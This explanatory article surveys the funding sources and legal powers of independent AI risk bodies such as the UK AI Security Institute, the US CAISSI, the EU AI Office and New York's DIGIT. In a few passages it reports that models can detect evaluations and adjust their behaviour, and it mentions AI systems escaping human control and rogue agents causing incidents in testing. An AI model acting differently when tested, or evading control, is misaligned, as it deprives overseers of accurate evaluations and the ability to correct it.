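# Funding and legal powers of independent AI safety and risk bodies

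## What independent AI risk bodies do, who pays for them and what powers they have

Independent AI risk bodies are public or private organisations that assess the risks of advanced AI and are not controlled by the developers they assess. They test models for dangerous capabilities, collect reports of accidents, write testing methods and standards, and advise governments. They focus mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several laws set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, and count a developer as "large" once its annual revenue passes $500 million.

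Governments first set up bodies of this kind in 2023. That November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government turned a taskforce that had been working since April into its AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States announced its own institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something close to one. Most of these bodies depend on budgets that a government can cut and on information that developers provide voluntarily. Proposals to change this differ over who should pay for the bodies and how much legal power they should have.

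### The kinds of body

The best-known bodies are government institutes. Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that deal only with the safety of advanced AI systems and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is safety evaluation, in which testers give a model a series of tasks to find out, for instance, how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do related research, work on standards, and cooperate with other governments and industry.

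Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, keeping its initials. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) classes it as an advisory body and notes that it evaluates models before and after release.

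Its American counterpart, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include testing models for capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. Unusually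 for a body that assesses risk, its tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Other public offices enforce rules. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues observe that it has a much broader and stronger mandate than the first-wave institutes, although it also has a safety unit and evaluates models in much the same way as the institutes. In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will then have to register, publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the trade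 news site The Paypers.

Some international scientific panels review existing research for governments but do not test AI models themselves. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created another, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The EU has its own scientific panel, which has a formal role under the AI Act.

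Private bodies are more varied. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can complete without help. Universities also host evaluators, such as a new centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. The United States also has federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under contract to government departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes them as assessors of frontier AI, partly because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, which prevents them from taking developers' money. A newer idea is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to check whether a developer or system meets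 set requirements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would subject frontier developers to review by IVOs.

### What the bodies need to know, and what that costs

All of these bodies depend on knowledge sharing, in which developers and states give them model access, test results, incident reports and methods, and the bodies share these with each other.

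Model access matters most to an evaluator. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore frequently give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements with developers allow for work in classified settings. Under a voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, a 2026 federal order, the government asks participating developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected outside partners.

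Incident reports describe what went wrong in use or in testing. They are more useful when someone collects them in a database and can check whether a failure at one company has already occurred at another. The reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A bill before Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a national board to establish the causes of major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, and recommend ways to prevent them from happening again. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. This protection would presumably make it easier for companies to speak frankly about their mistakes.

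Institutes also share knowledge with one another. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would exchange information on frontier capabilities, research findings and evaluation practice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges, which are probably the surest way to pass on unwritten methods.

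The first cost is staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private firms. He wanted an organisation that could bring them in for limited tours of duty. Computing is the next cost, even for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hansen, in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, described NIST's search for companies that could get a newly released model running quickly, increase capacity at short notice and keep no data from the sessions. The last requirement protects the evaluator's secrets, since anyone who saw a log of its questions could tell which attacks it was trying. Developers also have secrets to protect, such as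 unreleased products and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. If an evaluator cannot keep these safe, a developer has a good reason to refuse access.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A risk body therefore needs both the right to read a developer's files and staff who can design tests and judge the results themselves.

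### Who pays, and what the body may do

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK government, for example, promised AISI more money in October 2026 as part of its annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Philanthropists support many of the non-profit evaluators. The two main ways developers can pay are user fees and levies. A user fee is a charge for a specific review or service from a public body. A levy is a payment that the law requires from a class of firms for a stated purpose. A levy that divides a body's costs among the firms in proportion to a measure such as revenue is a pro rata assessment. International organisations can also receive assessed contributions, the shares of a budget that member states must pay under an agreed scale. A law may ring-fence money from any of these sources, so that the body can spend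 it only on the purpose for which the state collected it.

A body's source of funding does not determine its powers. The EU AI Office and AISI are both publicly funded, but only the AI Office has a law to enforce. A legislature could tax developers to pay for a purely advisory institute, or give an institute funded by general taxation the power to halt a release. People confuse funding with powers partly because one act often settles both. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers to make disclosures and charges them for the office that oversees those disclosures.

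A US proposal shows that a body can gain a secure legal basis without gaining any power over developers. CAISI never had formal authorisation from Congress. A draft bill of June 2026 would have set out its existence and duties in statute, so that the executive could not change them alone, and would have authorised regular funding. But the centre's guidelines and standards would have remained voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors later split the draft into eleven bills, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena reported.

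### Five steps of power

The powers that such bodies have, or that people want for them, fall on a scale of five steps.

1. Publish. The body studies whatever it can obtain, publishes its findings and gives advice. Nobody has to supply it with anything or to answer it.
2. Demand information. The body has an information power, a legal right to demand documents, model access or answers, with a penalty for refusal.
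3. Require a response. A government or firm has a duty to respond: it must answer the body's advice in public, and it remains free to reject that advice.
4. Set conditions. The body can make the training, release or use of a model depend on particular measures, such as an added safeguard or an outside audit.
5. Stop. The body can delay, suspend or prohibit the training, release or use of a model.

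The powers are ordered from least to most interference with a developer, and a body can hold a later power without every earlier one. For example, an advisory council might have a right to a public reply but no right to see documents. The scale has some theoretical support in the account of accountability that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. On that account, accountability requires information about an actor's conduct, a debate in which the actor must justify that conduct, and a judgment with consequences. A body on the first step depends on others for all three. The second step provides the information, the third provides the debate, and judgment with consequences begins at the fourth.

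The scale measures a body's own legal authority, not its influence or the powers of the state behind it. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of that department, is on the first step of the scale. It appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer describes it as more influential across its government, since it contributes to other regulators' work and cooperates with the national cyber security agency.

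### Three senses of independence

An AI risk body is independent of developers if the companies it assesses cannot shape its findings through ownership, money or threats to withhold access. A body without this independence may be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of the companies it is meant to oversee. Refusing developers' money is not enough to prevent this, because companies can still use the other two channels. AISI and CAISSI, for example, are government-funded but still need the companies' goodwill to see a model before release.

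A body is independent of ministers if the government of the day cannot rewrite or suppress its findings, or reorganise it at will. AISI has little formal protection against such interference. Andy Burnham abolished its parent department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, so the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The prime minister had the power to make this change, though it may have brought the institute closer to the centre of government.

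Independence from donors is mainly a concern for non-profits. A foundation with firm views about AI can influence which risks an evaluator studies without changing its results. An evaluator with one large donor would also find it hard to disappoint that donor.

Congress funds CAISI, so no developer can cut its budget, but the centre lacks the same independence from the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which also relies on anonymous sources, reports that three senior officials are moving there, and that a White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre has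 also stopped publishing its research, although NIST's website still carries an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

The table compares eight bodies as they stood in late 2026. Six can only publish. DIGIT is on the second step because the main duties it will oversee are duties to disclose. No body's highest power is to require a response or to set conditions. The EU AI Office is on the top step. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine providers that refuse.

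| Body | Legal basis | Source of money | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of the Cabinet Office; no act of its own | UK government budget | 1. Publish |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Part of NIST; no authorising act from Congress | Federal budget | 1. Publish (reports halted) |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act; part of the European Commission | EU budget | 5. Stop (through the Commission) |
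| New York DIGIT | RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Assessment on large frontier developers | 2. Demand information |
| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Centre at a state university | Donations and capital | 1. Publish |
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from governments at the Bletchley summit | UK government, for the first two editions | 1. Publish |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | United Nations | 1. Publish |
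| METR | Private non-profit | Donations | 1. Publish |

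## The case for states paying

Much of what an AI risk body learns is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that nobody can easily be excluded once it is published. If the UK's AISI publishes a way to detect models that behave well only when tested, an institute in Tokyo can use it the next day at no cost to the UK, and so can a developer that contributed nothing. Markets supply too little of this kind of knowledge because most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. This is the main argument for paying out of taxes.

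Suppose a testing method costs $10 million to develop and would spare each of ten countries $3 million in harm. The method is worth $30 million to them together, but a country that developed it alone would lose $7 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to start. If all ten contribute $1 million each, every country gains $2 million. The same happens inside a country, where the government collects the contributions through taxes.

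*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about using public information to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. One of them described the expert teams behind deepfake detection, a neighbouring field, as "hanging on by a thread", although many organisations rely on their work.

Some safety knowledge has to be kept secret. A bank of test questions loses its value if developers see it, and nobody should publish instructions for a working attack. Institutes can share such material among themselves and keep it from everyone else, so in principle they could charge for it. But the customers most willing to pay would be the developers, and a body that depends on their fees has to worry about losing their business.

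A body funded from general taxation does not owe its budget to the companies it assesses. A company owes the same corporation tax whether AISI finds its model harmless or dangerous, and it cannot withhold the share that funds the institute. Whether developers' money actually changes an evaluator's findings is a separate question.

A legislature can also hold the spender to account. For fiscal year 2026, the US Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the centre now called CAISSI. The second figure is a maximum, so the centre was not guaranteed the full amount. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* takes both phrases from the explanatory statement that accompanied the act, which agencies normally follow. Members who want more funding can ask for it in public, as some did in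 a letter to the appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). They can also summon officials to explain what the money bought, whereas a foundation's trustees are unelected and nobody can call them before a committee.

### What governments spend now

AISI has the largest known budget of the specialised institutes. DSIT, the department that then ran it, put its funding at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this would maintain current operations. The annual amount does not rise with prices, so at 2% inflation it would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

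The government then raised AISI's funding by £120 million in the Budget of October 2026. If the institute spent that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

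The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. It has $10 million for 2026, the same sum that Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024/25. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027. The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, the centre's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

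It did not have the increase when the fiscal year began. By then Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The article is about military construction, which a stopgap law keeps largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. NIST's funding is presumably limited in the same way.

Araujo and colleagues put the EU AI Office's set-up funding at €46.5 million in 2024. The European Commission's budget covers the office's running costs, so it is hard to isolate an annual figure comparable to AISI's.

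These sums are small beside what developers spend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, ten times CAISI's budget for 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the cost of a single frontier training run to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars if trends at the time continued. CAISI's annual budget is 1% of the cost of a $1 billion run, and AISI's £60 million (about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is 8%.

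Testing a model costs far less than training one, so an evaluator does not need to match a developer's spending. But it must test every important model from every company, and it must hire from the same small pool of people as the developers. The gap in salaries therefore matters more than the gap in total spending.

### Donors in place of governments

Bollinger and colleagues agree that industry should not pay, but they would seek money from philanthropists before governments. They propose an international body to watch for AI systems that escape or exceed human control, and estimate that it would need about $50 million over its first two to three years. Most of this, they argue, should come from foundations that already work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. These foundations have funded technically demanding organisations before and can plan beyond the next election. They also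 avoid a conflict of interest that governments face, because the body would have to monitor deployments at home as well as abroad, and a government may be keener to hear about a rival's AI systems than about those of its own companies or ministries.

The paper acknowledges several problems with relying on foundations. They are not democratically accountable. Those that fund AI safety share particular assumptions about what the risks are and how soon they will arrive, which could affect what the body looks for and how it describes its findings. Most are American, with a smaller group in Britain, and analysts tend to adopt their funders' priorities. Elsewhere, a foundation close to a Gulf state's wealth fund, a Chinese technology company or a European industrial policy may have interests of its own. A foundation can also change its priorities faster than a country changes its government. This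 is in tension with the claim that foundations plan further ahead than politicians. Both can be true of different foundations, but a body that depends on two or three donors will not know whether their support is long-term until one of them leaves.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend an enforceable limit on the share that any one funder or region may provide, and would count company money that arrives through an intermediary foundation as company money. The limit on single funders is easy to meet. With a cap of 25%, a body that spends $20 million a year needs at least four donors and would keep at least $15 million if it lost any one of them. A regional limit is harder to meet. If American donors may provide at most 40% of the budget and everyone else can raise only $6 million, the total cannot exceed $10 million, however much Americans offer. Since most of the money is American at present,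 a strict regional cap would probably make the funding more balanced but the body much smaller.

The proposal is to add government money, paid jointly by several states through existing international arrangements so that no single government controls it. The disagreement with advocates of tax funding is therefore narrower than it first appears. Donors can start a body quickly, and the body can then seek state funding to keep going.

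Public funding does not always keep companies out either. Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will receive £165 million from the state and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). At face value the companies' contribution could exceed the taxpayer's, though credits cost them less than that to provide. The initiative's laboratory is meant to detect and track biological threats, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be at AISI, which judges the companies' own models. Bollinger and colleagues would accept such gifts only under explicit agreements that give the donor no say in research priorities or publication. They are most wary of donated computing, because an evaluator that runs on a developer's machines is in a poor position to assess that developer.

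techUK, the trade association that described the package, had also asked the government to give AISI more money. Its support does not compromise the institute. It does suggest that at least part of the industry sees a well-funded public tester as useful, which makes the budget easier to defend.

### How states could be obliged to pay

A state can bind itself to pay assessed contributions by joining an organisation whose founding treaty requires them. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the IAEA's statute, its General Conference of member states sets the scale of contributions, guided by the principles the United Nations uses for its own budget. A member that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond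 the member's control. Assessed contributions fund the regular budget, which includes inspections. Voluntary contributions to a separate fund pay for most of the agency's technical help to poorer countries.

The UN scale is based on capacity to pay. It starts from each country's share of the world's gross national income, which is then reduced for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per head. No country pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%. For 2025 to 2027, the United States is at the upper limit and China at about 20%.

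The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has a trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions. This works because the panel costs little to run. The scientists who write its reports receive no salary from it, and the fund mainly pays for meetings, a small secretariat and travel for authors from developing countries. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, several European governments increased their payments and the panel completed its next round of reports. An institute that tests AI models could not copy this arrangement as easily, because it has to employ engineers and buy computing.

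The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI falls between the two models. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 gave it no budget of its own and asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. The UN therefore pays for the panel's staff work mainly from money it already has, part of which comes from compulsory dues. UN rules also let the Secretary-General accept voluntary contributions. States thus pay for the panel indirectly, and they could cut off its funding without breaking any separate commitment to it. This leaves the panel in a weak position when the UN is short of money. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned members that unpaid dues were pushing the organisation towards financial collapse. The following month the United States, the UN's largest contributor, voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

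The European Union has a third, smaller arrangement. Article 69 of the AI Act allows member states to call on experts from the EU's scientific panel for help in enforcing the act, and the states may have to pay fees for this help. The Commission sets the structure and level of the fees in a separate implementing act. It must consider cost-effectiveness and the need for every member state to have effective access to the experts.

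Assessed contributions are based on a state's wealth, whereas fees are based on how much it uses the service. If ten days of advice cost €10,000, Malta would pay the same as Germany, although Malta has fewer specialists and so needs the advice more. A regulator with a tight budget might decide not to ask. Fees can discourage frivolous requests and recover some costs, but they cannot support an institution, because states pay only when they request advice.

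### Dividing a $30 million budget

Suppose that 74 states set up a testing body with an annual budget of $30 million, somewhat more than the annual cost of the monitoring body that Bollinger and colleagues propose. The calculation has two steps:

- share = the state's adjusted national income ÷ the adjusted national income of all members
- bill = share × $30 million

If members' adjusted incomes total $20 trillion, a state with an adjusted income of $4 trillion has a 20% share and owes $6 million. The table shows one possible distribution. The last column gives the bills if State B refuses to pay and the others cover its share in proportion to their own.

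| Member | Share | Annual bill | Bill if the others cover State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 22% | $6.6 million | $8.25 million |
| State B | 20% | $6 million | Unpaid |
| State C | 10% | $3 million | $3.75 million |
| State D | 8% | $2.4 million | $3 million |
| 20 middle-sized states | 1.5% each | $450,000 each | $562,500 each |
| 50 small states | 0.2% each | $60,000 each | $75,000 each |

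State B's refusal leaves the body with $24 million, a 20% cut. If the body accepts the loss, and $21 million goes on salaries and leases that it cannot end within the year, the money it can freely allocate falls by two thirds, from $9 million to $3 million. It would probably cut computing and new tests.

If the others cover the gap instead, each pays 25% more. State A would then pay 27.5% of the budget. If each state's share is capped at 22%, as at the UN, State A still pays $6.6 million and everyone else pays about 34% more than before. Some of them may then reconsider their own membership.

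A reserve gives the members time. The body needs $6 million to cover State B's share for one year, and a 5% surcharge on all bills would raise that in four years. If State B has still not paid when the reserve runs out, the members face the same choice between cutting the body's budget and paying more.

### Cuts, political control and free riders

The most common objection to state funding is that a legislature can withdraw it from one year to the next. The American record supports this only in part, because Congress used its annual vote to block a proposed cut for 2026. NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, which it counted as a decrease of about $628 million. Congress instead gave it $1,183.9 million, not counting projects that individual members had added, according to Gates and Szakal. The uncertainty is still a drawback for recruitment, since an engineer choosing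 between CAISI and a private firm in the summer of 2025 would have seen the request and could not have known the outcome.

Writing the centre into law would make it somewhat more secure. The House science committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But in the American system an authorisation permits spending without providing the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate funds each year.

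Multi-year settlements are the usual remedy, and Britain's plan to 2029/30 is one. It lets AISI plan further ahead than CAISI can, but it does not bind the government. DSIT described the figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that was not delivering. In its 2026/27 spending plans, it added that allocations might change during the year and that ministers would decide how to redeploy any underspend. DSIT no longer exists. AISI came through the reorganisation with more money because the new government wanted it to, and the settlement could not have protected its budget otherwise.

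Even funding that a legislature has already approved can be withdrawn. For decades, the US Congress approved money for public broadcasting two years ahead to protect broadcasters from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion. Because a legislature can undo its own promises, a multi-year settlement protects an institute only through the trouble and publicity that breaking it would cause. That may not be much protection for an institute with few voters behind it.

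A government can also steer a body by saying what new money is for. The 2027 request would give CAISI $17 million more to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, work that any risk body might want to do. But it also ties the increase to American AI's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" and to the study of frontier models from China. An institute that accepts the money on these terms has less time to examine American models for problems that its government would prefer not to publicise. Setting out the institute's duties in law and ring-fencing its budget would help more than a longer settlement, which would still let the government decide what the money is for.

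Public attention is unreliable too. The Straits Times linked Britain's extra £120 million to several months of growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security incidents during testing. Funding prompted by alarm may be cut once the alarm fades. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 43 runs of a policy simulation, in which players tended to pay attention to AI safety early on, then become complacent after taking their first steps. The risk of fading attention is perhaps the best reason to set budgets for several years while ministers are still worried.

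The main difficulty between states is free riding. A minimum share ensures that every member pays something, but the UN's minimum of 0.001% is too low to be useful to a small body. On a budget of $30 million it comes to $300, so if 100 very small states joined the body in the example, they would bring in only $30,000. A minimum of 0.1% would raise $3 million from them, half of what State B withheld. But each would then owe $30,000, and some would stay out and read the published reports for free.

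The body can withhold benefits from states that do not pay, such as votes, places for their staff and unpublished test results. Belfield proposes a stronger measure, under which only countries that comply with the international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. He considers this enforceable because many stages of chip production involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear materials and equipment under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. His condition covers safety rules rather than payment, but members could add payment to it, since chips can be withheld from countries that do not pay, unlike the benefits of safety research.

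The threat of losing chip access or a vote is weakest against the states whose money matters most. The United States has little reason to fear losing access to chips that its own companies design, and losing its vote at UNESCO did not make it pay. It stopped paying its 22% of UNESCO's budget in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in 2013. It resumed payment only when it rejoined in 2023, and two years later it announced that it would leave again. The IAEA's statute makes a departing member pay for the year in which it withdraws. A new AI body could extend this to two or three years, which would give the remaining members time to agree on a new scale of contributions, provided that the departing state honoured the rule.

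## The case for making developers pay by law

A government that does not want to depend on its own yearly budget, or on other governments, can require developers to pay. The argument is that developers create the risk, know the most about it and profit from the product. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for AI. The paper is about IVOs, the licensed private verifiers, but the reasoning applies just as well to a public institute.

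### From risk to payment

Frontier models need testing only because developers train them. On this view, testing is a cost of making the product, like crash tests for cars, and taxpayers who cover it are subsidising the developer. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which since 1992 have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Drug companies need that review before they can sell those products, but AI developers in the United States need no such approval, so they have little reason to pay unless a law requires it.

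Developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as which tests a model failed during training. Kalkar and colleagues, citing the economist Steven Shavell, argue that this is not enough reason to leave the checking to developers, because a company with the best information may still spend too little on understanding or reducing a danger.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared letting victims sue after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand as ways of making people careful. He found that the choice depends on how much the authority knows about the risk compared with the private party, whether that party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

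Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safety measure that removed the risk for $40 million a year would be worth buying. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. If victims could prove responsibility only half the time, that loss would fall to $5 million, and the threat of lawsuits would not persuade the developer to spend the $40 million.

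Safety rules could close the gap if the regulator knew which rules to set. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell concluded that regulation also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator knows too little about the risk.

Shavell compared lawsuits with rules, and Kalkar and colleagues extended his argument to a levy. The extension is reasonable because a risk body uses its money to learn what the regulator does not know. But charging careful and careless companies the same amount does not make either more careful, so any gain in safety has to come from what the body learns and what somebody then does about it. A risk body also cannot find out which tests a model failed just by having money, so a levy works best when the law also makes developers share information.

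Businesses that adopt AI can also create risk. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, for example, can cause harm that the developer never foresaw. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have these businesses contribute too, once the market for verification has grown to include them.

### What a compulsory charge changes

A levy set as a share of revenue grows with the industry. At 0.1%, developers with a combined revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, or $100 million if their revenue doubled. But if their revenue halved, the body would lose half its income, possibly just as struggling companies were cutting their own safety staff. New York avoids this problem by charging developers for what its oversight costs, however much they earn.

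Under a compulsory levy, as under general taxation, a developer also has to keep paying even if it dislikes a report. Meta, by contrast, can stop funding the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take that money back to punish the board for a ruling. But the board will eventually spend that money, and Meta decides whether to add more. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that this arrangement still relies on the company's goodwill, as does most independent evaluation of AI today.

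A developer that doesn't want to pay can still leave, sue or lobby. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to New Jersey would still have to pay unless it also gave up its New York customers. Lawsuits and lobbying are more promising. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Developers that want to stop paying will probably sue or lobby together, since no single company can withdraw its share.

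### New York's assessment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only large frontier developers have to pay. These are developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company has to pay. Frontier developers below the threshold owe nothing but must still report safety incidents.

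The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which houses DIGIT, charges the developers "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify the measure used to set each share. The charge covers the operating expenses of administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Indirect costs presumably include rent and a share of the department's lawyers. They would not include general safety research or the new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which according to The Paypers is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

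A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share and filing a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners, among other things. The stated penalty for not paying is milder than a ban. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that the developer pays twice, once for the debt and once as a penalty, or that DIGIT merely collects the debt, in which case the developer loses nothing by waiting.

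| Duty | Who has it | When | Penalty attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the assessment | Large frontier developers | When DFS requires it | An amount equal to the assessments owed |
| File a disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | $1,000 a day |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
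| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for large developers only |

The attorney general can sue for the larger fines, but the act does not list non-payment among the violations that carry them. She might instead use her office's general power to act against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

DFS does not appear to have charged any developer yet. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* lists paying assessments among developers' duties under the act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after 17 November 2026, also mentions the payments but gives no amount or due date.

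Taxpayers are covering the cost of implementing the act for now. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* from the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. If DFS later charged that amount to five developers equally, each would owe $2.08 million. Even a single developer paying the full amount would owe only about 2% of its revenue if that revenue were $500 million.

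The eventual cost depends on how large DIGIT becomes, which the state has not announced. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director in September 2026. WRFA reported that DFS staff with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the act, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT within months.

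### Reports alongside the money

The RAISE Act also gives DIGIT information that it could not buy. Every three months, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Internal use means use within the company, such as to write code, and can begin long before release. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to National Law Review, DFS guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

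The 72-hour deadline for incident reports starts when a developer concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone the report by prolonging its investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

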